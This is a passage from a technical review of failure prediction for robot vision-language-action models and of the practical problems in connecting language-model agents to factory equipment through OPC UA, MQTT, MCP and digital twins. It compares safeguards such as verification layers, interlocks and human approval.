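Their simulated tests again show that calibration error alone can mislead. A predictor that always gave the overall success rate had an expected calibration error of 0.017 but an AUROC of 0.5. VLAConf had a larger calibration error, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and VLAConf's was also better, at 0.068 compared with 0.094.

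The confidence could also guide requests for help. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts. When a stronger model briefly took over in the 10% of attempts that VLAConf rated riskiest, success rose to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when it helped in a random 9%. Success was lower, at 92.0%, when it helped in 30% of attempts. The 94.7% figure is probably optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose which attempts to assist after viewing complete recordings, which a live monitor cannot do.

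The results on a physical arm are weaker than they first appear, although Huang and colleagues conclude from 151 attempts that the signal remains informative. The table compares VLAConf's Brier scores (lower is better) with those of a forecast that always equals the task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
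| Toy duck into a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows beforehand. Still, VLAConf does not beat it on any task, so these figures give no evidence that VLAConf could tell good attempts from bad ones on the real robot.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, November 2026) tries to make a model's own action probabilities useful for predicting failure. It starts with OpenVLA, which outputs seven tokens for each movement. The probabilities of these tokens did not predict failure, with an AUROC of 0.4485, slightly worse than chance. The model can assign high probabilities to its movements even after the robot has missed the object.

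Godwin then trained the model on pairs of moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, taken at about the same relative time. If $c^+$ is the average confidence at the successful moment and $c^-$ at the failed one, training minimises

$$\left[\max(0,\; 0.2 - c^+ + c^-)\right]^2$$

which is zero once the successful moment has a lead of at least 0.2. The AUROC rose to 0.7392, averaged over three training runs. But the training also changed how the robot moved, and average success fell from 58 to 55 of 100 simulated tasks. A simple linear formula that reads the unchanged model's internal state reached 0.6436. The difference between the two is not statistically conclusive, and the linear formula leaves the robot's behaviour alone, so it may be the better choice in practice. Godwin did not set an alarm threshold or test a physical robot, and a good ranking of failures does not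 make the confidence values calibrated.

| | Disagreement between copies | VLAConf | CalVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | π0.5 | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
| Simulated conditions | Changed | Familiar | Familiar |
| AUROC | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.739 |
| Labelled failures needed | A few, for adjustment | Yes, for the final curve | Yes, for training |
| Changes the robot's movements | No | No | Yes |
| Attempts on a real robot | 50, one task | 151, three tasks | None |

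The AUROC values come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf under changed conditions, but they refitted its curve for each set of changes using labelled attempts from that set. A factory could do this after a planned change of product, but not for a camera that someone knocked out of place an hour ago.

### Difficult tasks and bad attempts

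A score can look good because it separates difficult tasks from easy ones, even if it cannot predict which attempts at a given task will fail. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, examined this with SmolVLA, a small open model, on ten simulated tasks. Their score measures how far the robot's first view of the scene is from its training demonstrations. It had a correlation of 0.77 with the tasks' success rates, about the same as the disagreement between two separately trained models (0.75). But the number of training demonstrations for each task had a higher correlation, at 0.82.

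Within a single task, the scores predicted little. After the model had trained on additional demonstrations, the AUROC for failures was between 0.54 and 0.61 for Keller and colleagues' two scores and the two main measures of disagreement. This is partly because 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeated attempts from the same starting situation, which a score that depends only on the first image cannot predict.

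This is discouraging for a production line that performs one task thousands of times, where the operator already knows the task and wants to know which grasp will fail. A monitor that follows the attempt has more information. For π0.5, VLAConf's average Brier score improved from 0.082 before the robot moved to 0.067 during the attempt. The black-cup experiment also involved only one task, so Lee and Har's result there can't come from recognising difficult tasks.

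### Alarms before the failure

Waiting for more evidence makes a prediction easier but leaves less time to use it. Lee and Har report that their alarm came, on average, 56% of the way through a failed attempt. That figure doesn't show whether the alarm came before the mistake, since a robot may drop a part early and keep moving until time runs out.

In November 2026, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues tested the timing directly in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They collected 3,180 attempts and had Google's Gemini mark from the videos when each failure began, defined as the moment the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the robot model's internal state. For failed attempts, they trained it only on the steps before the failure, so that it would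 learn to recognize what precedes a mistake rather than the aftermath, such as a dropped object.

The main measure is the share of failures that a detector catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%. The table compares VLA-TuG with a version of SAFE, an earlier detector that learns from all steps of failed attempts, and with a simple measure of distance from known successes and failures.

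| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE | Distance measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 67.8% | 62.5% | 71.2% |
| Simulation, unfamiliar skill | 39.0% | 30.1% | 15.9% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| Real robot, unfamiliar task | 25.8% | 25.1% | 19.6% |

On familiar tasks, these detectors catch a useful share of failures early, and the simple distance measure can compete with trained networks. On an unfamiliar task with a real robot, even the best is only a little better than random alarms. Detection takes little computing time. VLA-TuG adds 0.12 milliseconds to each decision on a graphics card, while the robot takes 400 milliseconds to carry out a simulated chunk of movements.

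Podolinsky and colleagues also set limits on both false alarms and missed failures, whereas most earlier methods limit only false alarms. Their procedure looks for a threshold that meets both limits and reports when it finds none. It found none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the limits. In the runs where it found one, both limits held on all familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for a standard conformal threshold. The limits were loose, allowing false alarms in 10% to 50% of successful attempts.

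An early alarm is useful only if something can correct the robot. In demonstrations, Podolinsky and colleagues paused the robot after an alarm, moved its gripper towards the right place and let it continue. The robot then picked up a toy mushroom it would otherwise have missed. They did not measure how often such corrections work.

The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of attempts, and its detector catches 70% of failures in time but raises false alarms in 10% of successful attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the detector catches 14 of the 20 failures and interrupts 98 of the 980 successes, so only one alarm in eight is correct.

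## What makes it hard to connect an agent to factory equipment?

Connecting an agent to factory equipment would be hard even if the agent always chose the right action, because most factories have several layers of computers between the agent and a motor. These layers hold different kinds of data, different people have permission to change them, and their response times range from milliseconds to hours.

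### From a customer's order to a motor

Engineers usually draw the layers as a pyramid, with business software at the top and sensors and motors at the bottom. The table uses the levels of the Purdue Model, a common version of this pyramid, to show how a hypothetical customer order for 200 pump housings is handled. The response times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Level | Systems | How the order appears there | Who changes it | Response time |
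|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5. Business | Planning and accounting software | 200 housings, delivery on Friday | Office staff | Hours to days |
| 3. Site | Manufacturing execution system, which schedules and tracks production | Run the job on line 2 after 14:00 | Production planners | Minutes to hours |
| 2. Line | Supervisory software and operator screens | Line 2 running, belt at 0.20 m/s | Operators | Seconds |
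| 1. Controller | PLC | `PartAtExit = TRUE` | Control engineers | Milliseconds |
| 0. Device | Sensors, motors, valves | 24 volts on a wire | The PLC | Milliseconds or less |

An agent that works across these levels needs a translation between them. When a housing reaches the exit sensor, a bit in the PLC changes from 0 to 1. For the conveyor, this means a part has arrived, while for the planning software it may mean one more housing is finished. In Xia's laboratory system, predefined rules turn the same signal into different event descriptions for controlling components and for planning production.

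Access is more restricted closer to the machines. Many plants separate the machine network from the office network, so that someone who breaks into an e-mail account cannot reach the controllers (PLCs) that run the machines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written for operators of critical infrastructure by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, places language models mostly on the business levels, where they may work with data exported from the machines. The agencies encourage designs that push data out of the machine network, so that the AI system has no lasting access to that network. This works for an agent that writes maintenance reports, but an agent that starts a conveyor has to send commands into the machine network, which the separation is meant to prevent.

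The levels also run at different speeds. A PLC scan usually takes milliseconds, but it can take more than a second for very large programs, according to *PLC Processor Scan*, a trade forum entry from Instrumentation Tools. A PLC that slow may miss a signal that comes and goes between two readings, in which case no agent at a higher level will receive it.

### OPC UA, MQTT and the Model Context Protocol

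Machines in a single plant may use several protocols to exchange data. Modbus, an older protocol that is still common, gives access to numbered registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to 65,535. Register 12 might contain 235, but the protocol doesn't indicate whether that means 23.5 degrees, 235 revolutions per minute or a fault code. The manufacturer's manual explains what each register means, but the plant may no longer have a copy.

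OPC UA carries data together with a description of it. An OPC UA server presents a machine as a tree of named objects and variables, so a program can search the tree for "temperature" and find out what type of value to expect. The server can also offer methods, which are functions such as `Inspect()` that other programs can call.

MQTT is a message service. A device publishes a short message under a topic, such as `line2/conveyor/state`, and a central program called a broker forwards it to every program subscribed to that topic. The sender doesn't need to specify the recipients, so engineers can add an agent without changing the existing ones.

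The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects the language model to factory equipment. An MCP server provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. When the model chooses a tool, the server carries out the call. A server for an inspection station might offer a tool called "inspect" and translate each call to it into the OPC UA method `Inspect()`, so the model doesn't need the machine's network address. MCP standardises only the form of a tool, so somebody still has to find out what each of a machine's registers contains and describe it in words the model can use.

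*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) built MCP servers for Modbus, MQTT and OPC UA and ran them against simulated devices. To test the connection alone, it used fixed sequences of calls instead of a language model. All 480 runs under normal conditions succeeded. Translating the calls took little time, with a median delay of 1.4 milliseconds for Modbus, 1.7 for MQTT and 7.3 for OPC UA, although listing every variable in the simulated OPC UA plant took 104 milliseconds. Everything ran on one computer, and a real network would add to these delays.

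The servers also catch some bad commands. If an agent tries to write 70,000 to a Modbus register, the server returns an error that identifies the problem. Without this check, the software might keep only the last 16 bits and write 4,464 instead. But the check cannot catch a wrong number within the permitted range, such as a belt speed of 300 instead of 30.

Permissions are still crude. An engineer can disable writing for a whole server, but once writing is enabled, every call has the same rights, whoever asked for it. Xavier and colleagues note that their system has no per-user permissions and no tamper-evident log. A trainee and a control engineer using the same assistant could therefore change the same settings, even if the plant's own software is set up to give them different rights.

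### A standard method for choosing the connection

Engineers were connecting software agents to controllers long before language models. IEEE (2021), the international engineering association, publishes recommended practice 2660.1 for this. According to its scope statement, the practice covers a decision-making layer on top of existing control platforms, mainly programmable logic controllers (PLCs).

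The IEEE recommended practice for industrial agents gives engineers a method for choosing an interface, but does not define one. *Alignment of the IEEE Industrial Agents Recommended Practice Standard* (Leitão, Karnouskos and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with examples. An agent can run on the machine's own controller or on another computer. It can call the machine directly or exchange messages through a broker, and both approaches allow a choice of technologies, such as OPC UA or MQTT. Experts rate each combination on a five-point scale for response time, scalability and reusability. An engineer then rules out the combinations that the equipment cannot support and weights each criterion.

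The weights can reverse the ranking, as these invented ratings show. The last two columns give the weighted averages, with the weight for response time listed first.

| Where the agent runs | Response time | Reusability | Weights 50/50 | Weights 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the controller | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| On another computer, through OPC UA | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Leitão and colleagues apply the method to one robot at two stages. While the manufacturer is building the robot, the agent only monitors it, and response time and scalability count equally. In this case, the method recommends running the agent on another computer and connecting it through OPC UA. Once the robot is welding on a production line, response time counts for 80% and the robot's controller can host an agent, so the method recommends running the agent there. For switching street lights, where scalability counts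 for 60%, the method ranks MQTT first.

The advice for the welding robot is hard to follow with a language model. Older kinds of agent can be small programs, but a language model large enough to be useful does not fit on an ordinary robot controller or PLC. This usually rules out the option rated best for fast control. The ratings supplied with the practice are also only indicative, and IEEE published the practice in January 2021, before anyone had experience with language models in this role.

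### Agents in a simulated six-module factory

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines OPC UA, MQTT and MCP. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, simulated a factory modelled on a real demonstration line. Its hexagonal conveyor has one module on each side. One module supplies empty plates and two place wooden blocks on them. The others inspect the products, remove the blocks from faulty ones and hand over the good ones for delivery.

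Each module has its own OPC UA server, and an MCP server exposes the module's methods to an agent as tools. Before every decision, software adds the current state of the factory to the prompt, including each plate's location and the last inspection result. It also hides tools that can't be used at that moment, so an agent cannot order an inspection when the inspection module is empty.

Köhle and colleagues compared three architectures. In the orchestrator architecture, a central agent runs the conveyor and gives tasks to a specialist agent for each module. In the peer-to-peer architecture, the six module agents message one another over MQTT, and each can move plates only from its own side of the conveyor. In the monolithic architecture, a single agent controls everything. The researchers ran each architecture ten times on each of nine challenges, at a sampling temperature of 0.3. The table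 shows the share of runs that completed the order.

| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5. Single orders, including a refill and one defective block | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6. Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7. One module holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8. A module reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
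| 9. The conveyor reports success but the plate stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Mean of all nine | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The means are high because most of the challenges are easy for all three architectures. On the last three challenges alone, the orchestrator averaged 63% and the other two architectures each averaged 80%.

Challenges 8 and 9 are silent faults. In challenge 9, the function `MovePlate` reports that a plate has moved clockwise from side 0 to side 1, although it is still at side 0. The agent has to notice that the report contradicts the factory state, infer that this part of the belt is not working, and send the plate the other way round the hexagon. The orchestrator did this in all ten runs. Köhle and colleagues attribute its success to its narrower job, which was to plan routes while specialists handled assembly and inspection. The single agent had to handle everything in one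 growing conversation and often retried until it ran out of time. In the peer-to-peer architecture, no agent could replan the whole route, so information about the fault had to pass from one agent to the next. These two architectures succeeded in 50% and 40% of runs, a difference of one run, which is too small to rank them.

In challenge 7, all the machines worked, but every block in the first assembly module was defective, while the second module held good blocks of the same types. In its failed runs, the orchestrator went back and forth between the assembly and inspection agents without ever switching modules, and used about two million tokens on average before timing out. Its two successful runs took 258 and 292 tool calls, while an agent that knew about the defect beforehand would have needed only 18. The single agent switched modules in all ten runs, and in one of them it wrote, "maybe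 I should try the other assembly module".

Each step of such a loop is reasonable by itself, because a rejected product normally needs another attempt, so the mistake is visible only in the pattern of rejections. The orchestrator may have followed its prompt too closely, since the prompt specified which module handles which block and where a plate goes after inspection. But the single agent's prompt also contained a step-by-step workflow, so these rules cannot be the whole explanation, and Köhle and colleagues did not test possible causes separately. Ordinary software could have ended the loop by counting the rejections from each module.

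In a test of how much the factory state helps, the single agent ran without it and had to work out where everything was from its own past actions. The mean solve rate was 88% without the state and 93% with it, a difference of about five runs in 90. Most of the difference came from the challenges with faults, where removing the state lowered success from 40% to 20% in challenge 9 and from 100% to 90% in challenges 7 and 8. The effect makes sense, because an agent without the state cannot easily tell a broken belt from a mistake in its own record, but the evidence comes from very few runs. The test may also understate the effect, because the software that hides impossible tools presumably still used the true state.

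That state is more reliable in the simulation than it would be in a factory. The simulation publishes an event whenever something actually changes, so if the plate doesn't move, the state stays correct even if the conveyor reports success. A real line would need a separate sensor on each side of the hexagon to provide the same information. If the software instead updated the plate's recorded position whenever the conveyor reported success, a false report would make the state wrong too, and the agent would see no contradiction between them.

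The experiment used a single open-weight model, Gemma4:31B, and no physical equipment. A stronger model might get out of a loop sooner. Real equipment would add noisy sensors and network delays. A real belt may fail intermittently, which is harder to diagnose than a segment that never works.

### Seconds for the model, milliseconds for the machine

Mean run times in this experiment range from 48 seconds, for the single agent on the order with a refill, to 1,050 seconds, for the orchestrator in challenge 7. The longer figure is a little unclear because Köhle and colleagues say in one place that their means cover successful runs and in another that the 1,050 seconds come from failed runs. A PLC with a 10-millisecond scan completes 4,800 scans in 48 seconds and 105,000 scans in 1,050 seconds.

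A run contains many decisions, so it is fairer to compare a scan with a single tool call. The 48-second runs took 21 calls each, or about 2.3 seconds per call, which is as long as 230 scans. A belt running at 0.20 metres per second carries a plate 46 centimetres in that time, compared with 2 millimetres in one scan. If the model had to stop the belt itself, the plate would be far past the station before the command arrived, whereas a PLC can react almost as soon as the sensor detects the plate.

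Faster computers would shorten the delay but not make it predictable. A control loop must receive each answer by a fixed deadline, so the slowest response matters more than the average. A language model takes longer when it writes more reasoning, which it tends to do when something has gone wrong. In challenge 8, the orchestrator's mean time was 426 seconds, with a standard deviation of 290 seconds. Köhle and colleagues ran the model on their own graphics card because changing load on a cloud service would have made the times vary even more.

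The model therefore has to operate above the fast control loop and leave the motor and interlocks to the controller. If the model stalls, the controller can still finish the movement or stop it safely. CISA advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, partly because of latency, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

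Köhle and colleagues also propose taking the model out of the running process. Agents would work out in simulation how to fulfil an order, and an engineer would review the resulting program before it ran on the physical line. This solves the timing problem, but the finished program could not reason about a conveyor fault that first appears during production.

### A digital twin between the model and the machines

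In *An Architecture for Integrating Large Language Models with Digital Twins and Automation*, Xia, Jazdi and Weyrich connect the language model to the equipment through a software layer made up of digital twins, which they call the bridging layer. A twin gives the model a description of the equipment and its current state, along with functions that the model can call. In the laboratory version, this layer supplies the entries in the event log and carries out the model's commands through OPC UA or ROS, a common software framework for robots.

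A production process changes continuously, but a language model reads one prompt at a time. Xia and colleagues describe three ways to put the process into text:

- A snapshot gives the state of the system at one moment.
- An event log lists what has happened, in order.
- A plan lists the steps that should happen, and the model revises it if one of them fails.

For the plate on the faulty conveyor, a snapshot would show it at side 0, the event log would contain the command to move it, and the plan would have it at side 1 by now. To detect the fault, the agent has to compare two of these, and at least one has to come from a measurement of the plate's actual position.

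Xia tested the approach in four prototypes.

| Prototype | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning on a laboratory production line | 50 tasks in plain language | 88% of the plans ran and achieved the goal |
| Event-driven control of the same line | 100 recorded situations | GPT-4o chose 81% of commands correctly, and 100% after extra training |
| Setting the parameters of a simulated mixing process | Demonstration | It worked, but Xia gives no success rate |
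| Writing standard descriptions of equipment | Documents for 20 components | 62% to 79% of entries were usable without correction |

The extra training used recorded pairs of events and correct commands. It raised the small model Llama-3-8B's score from 37% to 96%, and GPT-4o's score on the unexpected situations from 41% to 100%. This does not show that training solves the problem of unexpected events, because a situation that resembles the training examples is no longer entirely unexpected. Xia recommends such training only where engineers can characterise the inputs in advance, because it changes how the model responds to everything else. One Mistral model improved overall from 29% to 45%, but its score on the unexpected situations fell from 19% to 9%.

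The last prototype deals with the work of building the twin. Each component needs a description that software can read, and the information is often scattered across manuals and data sheets in each manufacturer's own format. Xia used language models to convert such documents into the Asset Administration Shell, a standard format for describing industrial equipment. Seven people then checked 2,259 entries. Most types of field were more than 95% accurate, but an entry counted as usable only if every field was right. With five fields that are each correct 95% of the time, independently,

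$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so almost a quarter of the entries contain a mistake. An engineer still has to read all of them, since nothing marks the faulty ones. The models in this test included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and current ones would presumably make fewer mistakes.

Xia's work on the production line shows that a plain-language instruction can set real machines in motion through a digital twin. It doesn't show how much the twin contributes, because Xia did not run the same tasks without one. The closest comparison is Köhle and colleagues' test with and without the factory state, which used only a simulation. Xia's experiments with physical equipment also took place in a laboratory, with people watching throughout.

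### Older equipment and the upkeep of the state model

Many factories lack the kind of production line Xia used, which was made of separate modules with functions that software could call. CISA notes that much industrial equipment is old and lacks standard data formats. Xavier and colleagues write that a project in an existing plant often starts with an incomplete list of registers, addressing rules that differ between vendors, and only short periods when engineers may work on the production equipment.

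An adapter can translate an old protocol, but it cannot add a function the machine lacks. Suppose the PLC program of a 25-year-old packaging machine runs loading, sealing and unloading as one fixed cycle. An agent could start and stop the cycle but could not request unloading alone. An engineer would first have to divide the program into separate functions and retest the machine. For this reason, Xia sees limited use for the architecture in tightly coupled older systems.

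A shared protocol does not make machines from different manufacturers interchangeable. Two robots may both use OPC UA, yet one may have a function named "load" that takes millimetres, while the equivalent function on the other is named "fetch" and takes metres. In Köhle and colleagues' design, an engineer who replaces a module has to change only its MCP server. But the prompts also list which side each module is on and which blocks its magazines hold. If a worker swaps two magazines, the agent places the wrong blocks even though every protocol still works.

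Manufacturers can pay others to do some of this work. *Agent-Based Systems for Industrial Applications*, a web page from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, advertises connections through OPC UA and MQTT as well as custom adapters for existing systems, but it gives no measured results. CISA warns that buyers of components that already contain AI may not be able to see which functions make outside connections or change the usual engineering procedures, and it recommends that they demand this information in their contracts.

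Once the connection works, someone has to keep the state model, or digital twin, accurate. If a worker lifts a plate off the belt, no function call records it, and the twin still shows the plate unless a sensor detects the change. Such errors can also block the agent from acting if the software hides tools that are unusable according to the twin. If the twin shows a module as empty when it contains a plate, the software hides the "unload" tool, and the agent cannot remove the plate even if it suspects the plate is there.

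Lost messages have a similar effect. In ten trials, Xavier and colleagues restarted the MQTT broker while the system was running, and their adapter never reconnected within the one second the test allowed. It did recover in a separate test that allowed three seconds. If a plate moves during such a gap and no program resends the message, the twin will keep showing the old position.

All this work begins before the agent brings any benefit and continues alongside it. Xia and colleagues propose weighing the work against the benefit as a "Return on Intelligence", the human effort that the intelligent system saves compared with a conventional one. They expect the return to be negative for simple, repetitive jobs, where ordinary control programs are cheaper and need little attention. An agent can save more effort on a line that changes products every week, but each change may also require new descriptions,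 new prompts and another check that the twin still matches the machines.

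## What can stop a wrong output before it causes damage?

Liang and Tong propose four remedies for uncertain output: filtering the model's output, taking a vote among several answers, retrieving reference facts, and having a human review the result. They discuss these mainly as ways to improve text, and each works differently when the output is a command to a machine.

### What each remedy catches

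Liang and Tong's filter checks for factual errors, cases unlike the training data, and answers that do not fit the context. A factual check is of little use for a command such as `conveyor_2_run('forward', 13)`, which is neither true nor false. Whether the command is right depends on what is on the belt. A filter that examines only the command can reject a misspelt function or a running time above a fixed maximum. To reject a well-formed command that comes at the wrong moment, it also needs the machine's current state. If the recorded state wrongly shows a station as free, the filter will allow a transfer to an occupied station.

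The timing of the check also matters. Mandl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dhage ran agents repeatedly on regulated tasks to see whether the runs matched. Restricting the agents to fixed states, forcing their choice of tool and validating their output had mixed effects. When software also checked the format of the whole plan before the agent called any tool, most configurations became fully reproducible. A reproducible plan can still be a bad one. When an agent controls a machine, an early check also lets software reject the third step of a plan before the first step has moved anything.

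**Voting** removes mistakes that the models make separately. Suppose that in a share $s$ of situations all the models make the same mistake, and that otherwise each errs independently with probability $q$. The majority of three models is then wrong with probability

$$s + (1-s)(3q^2 - 2q^3)$$

If the rates of shared mistakes ($s$) and independent mistakes ($q$) are both 1%, a single model is wrong about 2% of the time and a majority of three about 1.03%. Adding a hundred more models would eliminate almost all the errors from independent mistakes, but the rate of shared mistakes would stay at 1%. Shared mistakes are likely on a machine because the models usually get the same signal names, manual and sensor readings. If the log wrongly shows that a gripper has closed, three good models will all vote to raise the lift.

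Averaging the outputs of several models can be unsafe when those outputs are numbers or movements. If one model steers a robot to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right, the average path goes straight into the obstacle. The models therefore have to vote on whole actions, with a rule for which actions count as the same. If the vote is split, the robot can stop and ask for help, much as KnowNo does when several options remain.

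**Retrieval** helps with recorded facts, such as a belt's maximum load or the meaning of an input signal. But old records can mislead. Ren and colleagues point out that a past fault case is useful only if you know the equipment's configuration and operating conditions at the time, so they attach these details to each record. Retrieval also can't provide the current position of a part on the belt, which has to come from a sensor.

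**Human review** can catch the widest range of mistakes, because a person may notice an open guard or an absurd order that nobody thought to write a rule for. This depends on the reviewer having enough time and information.

All four remedies check the command before it runs, so none can detect a silent fault, which shows up only in a measurement taken afterwards.

### Four designs and who has the last word

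These remedies are parts of larger designs. The most important feature of a design is who or what can reject the model's answer.

| Design | Last word before the machine moves | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a program, which engineers test before use | The engineer who releases the program | A fault that the tests do not provoke |
| The model sets goals for a conventional controller | The controller, within its fixed limits | A wrong goal inside those limits |
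| The model chooses from permitted functions | The interlocks in the control system | A wrong action that no interlock covers |
| A person approves each consequential action | That person | Whatever the person overlooks |

A factory can combine them, for instance by having a person approve the few permitted functions that could injure someone.

### Testing a program before use

When a model writes a program in advance, its output can vary freely until the engineer accepts one version. Mandl and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of their approach, in which a model works freely inside a bounded region and its result may leave only if it passes a fixed check. Before the model starts, the engineer writes down which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must meet. Several different programs may pass the check. The properties and conditions may not change while the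 model is working, so a model that fails the check cannot rewrite it in order to pass.

That rule addresses a weakness in PLCWorld, where a model wrote both the program and the checks, which let a misread signal through. If an engineer writes the conditions independently, a mistake like this gets through only if the engineer makes it too. That is less likely but can still happen, especially if the task description misled the model. Mandl and colleagues developed the approach for software development and have not tried it on machines.

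Engineers can test a language model's output in simulation. Pershing and colleagues describe how Luo and colleagues (2024) had a language model write control programs for construction assembly robots, then used simulation and user feedback to check and refine the programs. CISA recommends that operators test any AI system in industrial control in stages, starting with quick, simplified tests, moving on to realistic systems that include actual hardware, and only then testing in production. It adds that virtual controllers can speed up the work when physical effects do not need modelling. A gripper whose closing time varies does need tests that include physical effects, because those effects are what is being tested.

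### Setting goals for a conventional controller

Pershing, Stone and colleagues connected a language model to a small laboratory device at Brigham Young University (*LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*). The device has two heaters and two temperature sensors and stands in for drug factory equipment, where processes also heat up slowly and tend to overshoot.

The language model never sets a heater. A conventional method, model predictive control, does that. The controller uses equations for heat flow to predict the temperatures over the next several five-second steps, and it chooses the heater settings that minimise a total cost. In simplified form, the cost is

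$$\Phi = \sum_k \big(w_{\text{hi}}\,e_{\text{hi}}(k) + w_{\text{lo}}\,e_{\text{lo}}(k)\big) + \text{heater costs}$$

where $e_{\text{hi}}$ and $e_{\text{lo}}$ are the degrees by which the predicted temperature lies above or below a target band, and the weights $w$ set how much each degree counts. The heater costs penalise high power and abrupt changes.

An operator types a request in plain language. Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, translates it into new weights, limits or time constants, which determine how quickly the temperature should approach its target. Software then shows the proposed change, which reaches the controller only if the operator types "y".

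| The operator's request | What the model changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make temperature 1 faster and temperature 2 slower | Time constants from 30 seconds to 5 and 60 | Temperature 1 rose quickly but overshot by about 3 °C |
| Prevent overshoot | Both time constants to 60 seconds, plus some redundant settings | No overshoot, but a slower rise |
| Smooth out heater 2 | Penalty for changing its power from 0 to 10, then 20 | Smoother heating, but nearly 400 seconds to reach 40 °C |
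| Keep temperature 1 at 38–42 °C and heater 1 at 20–70% | Upper and lower limits for both | The heater stayed within its limits, but the temperature briefly passed 42 °C |

The last request shows how an approved command can have an unexpected effect. The controller treats the heater limits as hard, so it never considers a setting of 71%. The temperature limits are soft, so the controller adds a penalty for being one degree over the limit at 43 °C, but accepts that temperature if every alternative scores worse. The limits differ because a controller can set the heater's power directly but cannot immediately cool a warm object. The lower heater limit may have made things worse, because it prevented the controller from switching the heater off.

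The model translated the request correctly and the operator approved the right numbers, but neither step revealed that "keep below 42" meant "try to keep below 42". If 42 °C were the temperature at which a drug spoils, the plant would need a separate cut-off that switches off the power.

This design limits the damage from many errors, because the controller keeps to the hard limits however strange the goal is. However, the language model can propose changes to the heater limits. A limit protects against the model's errors only if the model cannot change it, and here the only safeguard is that the operator must type "y" to approve a change. The limits also don't stop a wrong goal that falls within them. If the model sets a target of 45 °C instead of 40 °C, the controller will heat to 45 °C.

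Pershing and colleagues demonstrated four kinds of request but give no error rate for the translations. Their results show that a fairly small model can adjust a controller from plain-language requests, which is useful for operators who have never tuned one. The results don't show how often an operator would notice a bad proposal.

### Permitted functions and interlocks

Ren and colleagues propose a verification system that checks each action before the agent's tools carry it out. It uses stored equations, rules and operating limits to check that the output is correctly formatted, each parameter is within range, the equipment is in the right state, the steps are in the right order and the action is consistent with physics. If the consequences remain unclear, it can run a simulation. The system then approves the proposal, returns it for revision or refers it to a person, and records the proposal,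 the evidence and the result.

Suppose the agent asks to run a conveyor forward for 30 seconds. The function exists, the agent has permission to use it, and 30 seconds is within the permitted range. But at 0.20 metres per second the belt would carry a part 6 metres, and the conveyor is only 4 metres long. Checking the duration alone would miss this mistake, so the check has to multiply speed by time and compare the result with the conveyor's length.

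A command that passes verification still has to go through the existing control system, where the interlocks apply. This second layer adds protection because it depends on different information. The verification system relies on stored knowledge and a recorded state, either of which may be out of date. The software that hides unusable tools from the agent in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory has the same weakness. An interlock can take its signal directly from a sensor. If a hand breaks the light beam in front of a press, the interlock stops the press regardless of what the model, the verification system or the digital twin contains.

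Interlocks cover only the dangers that engineers foresaw, and engineers usually design them to protect people and machines rather than products. An agent could send every good part to the scrap bin without triggering an interlock. The verification system is supposed to catch such errors, and it could if someone has written a rule about scrap. Ren and colleagues propose it as part of an architecture in a review article, so it is still unclear how many bad commands it would stop in practice.

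### A person who approves each action

In Ren and colleagues' architecture, an action that needs human authorisation waits until the system has recorded the approval. This is probably the hardest of the designs to implement well.

In April 2026, *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, by Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim, reviewed 180 publications, 76 of which apply language models or other generative AI in manufacturing. They found that operators mostly write prompts or supervise passively. Few studies specify how a person's judgement affects the decision or how the system uses a correction afterwards. Verification during operation is also inconsistent, even in monitoring and control, the most studied area. "Mostly" is their overall judgement, because they do not count the studies that give people each role. But their search accepted only papers that mention humans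 or operators in the title, abstract or keywords, so people are unlikely to have a stronger role in the papers it left out.

Approval also takes time. In Köhle and colleagues' fastest runs, the agent made a tool call every 2.3 seconds on average, or roughly 1,560 an hour. A person who needs 15 seconds to check each call can handle 240 an hour. Either the line slows to less than a sixth of its speed, or most calls go through without a real check. Some movements are too short for a person to approve individually. If a robot arm completes a correction in half a second, a person can only approve the range of permitted corrections in advance, and the final check is then made by whatever enforces that range.

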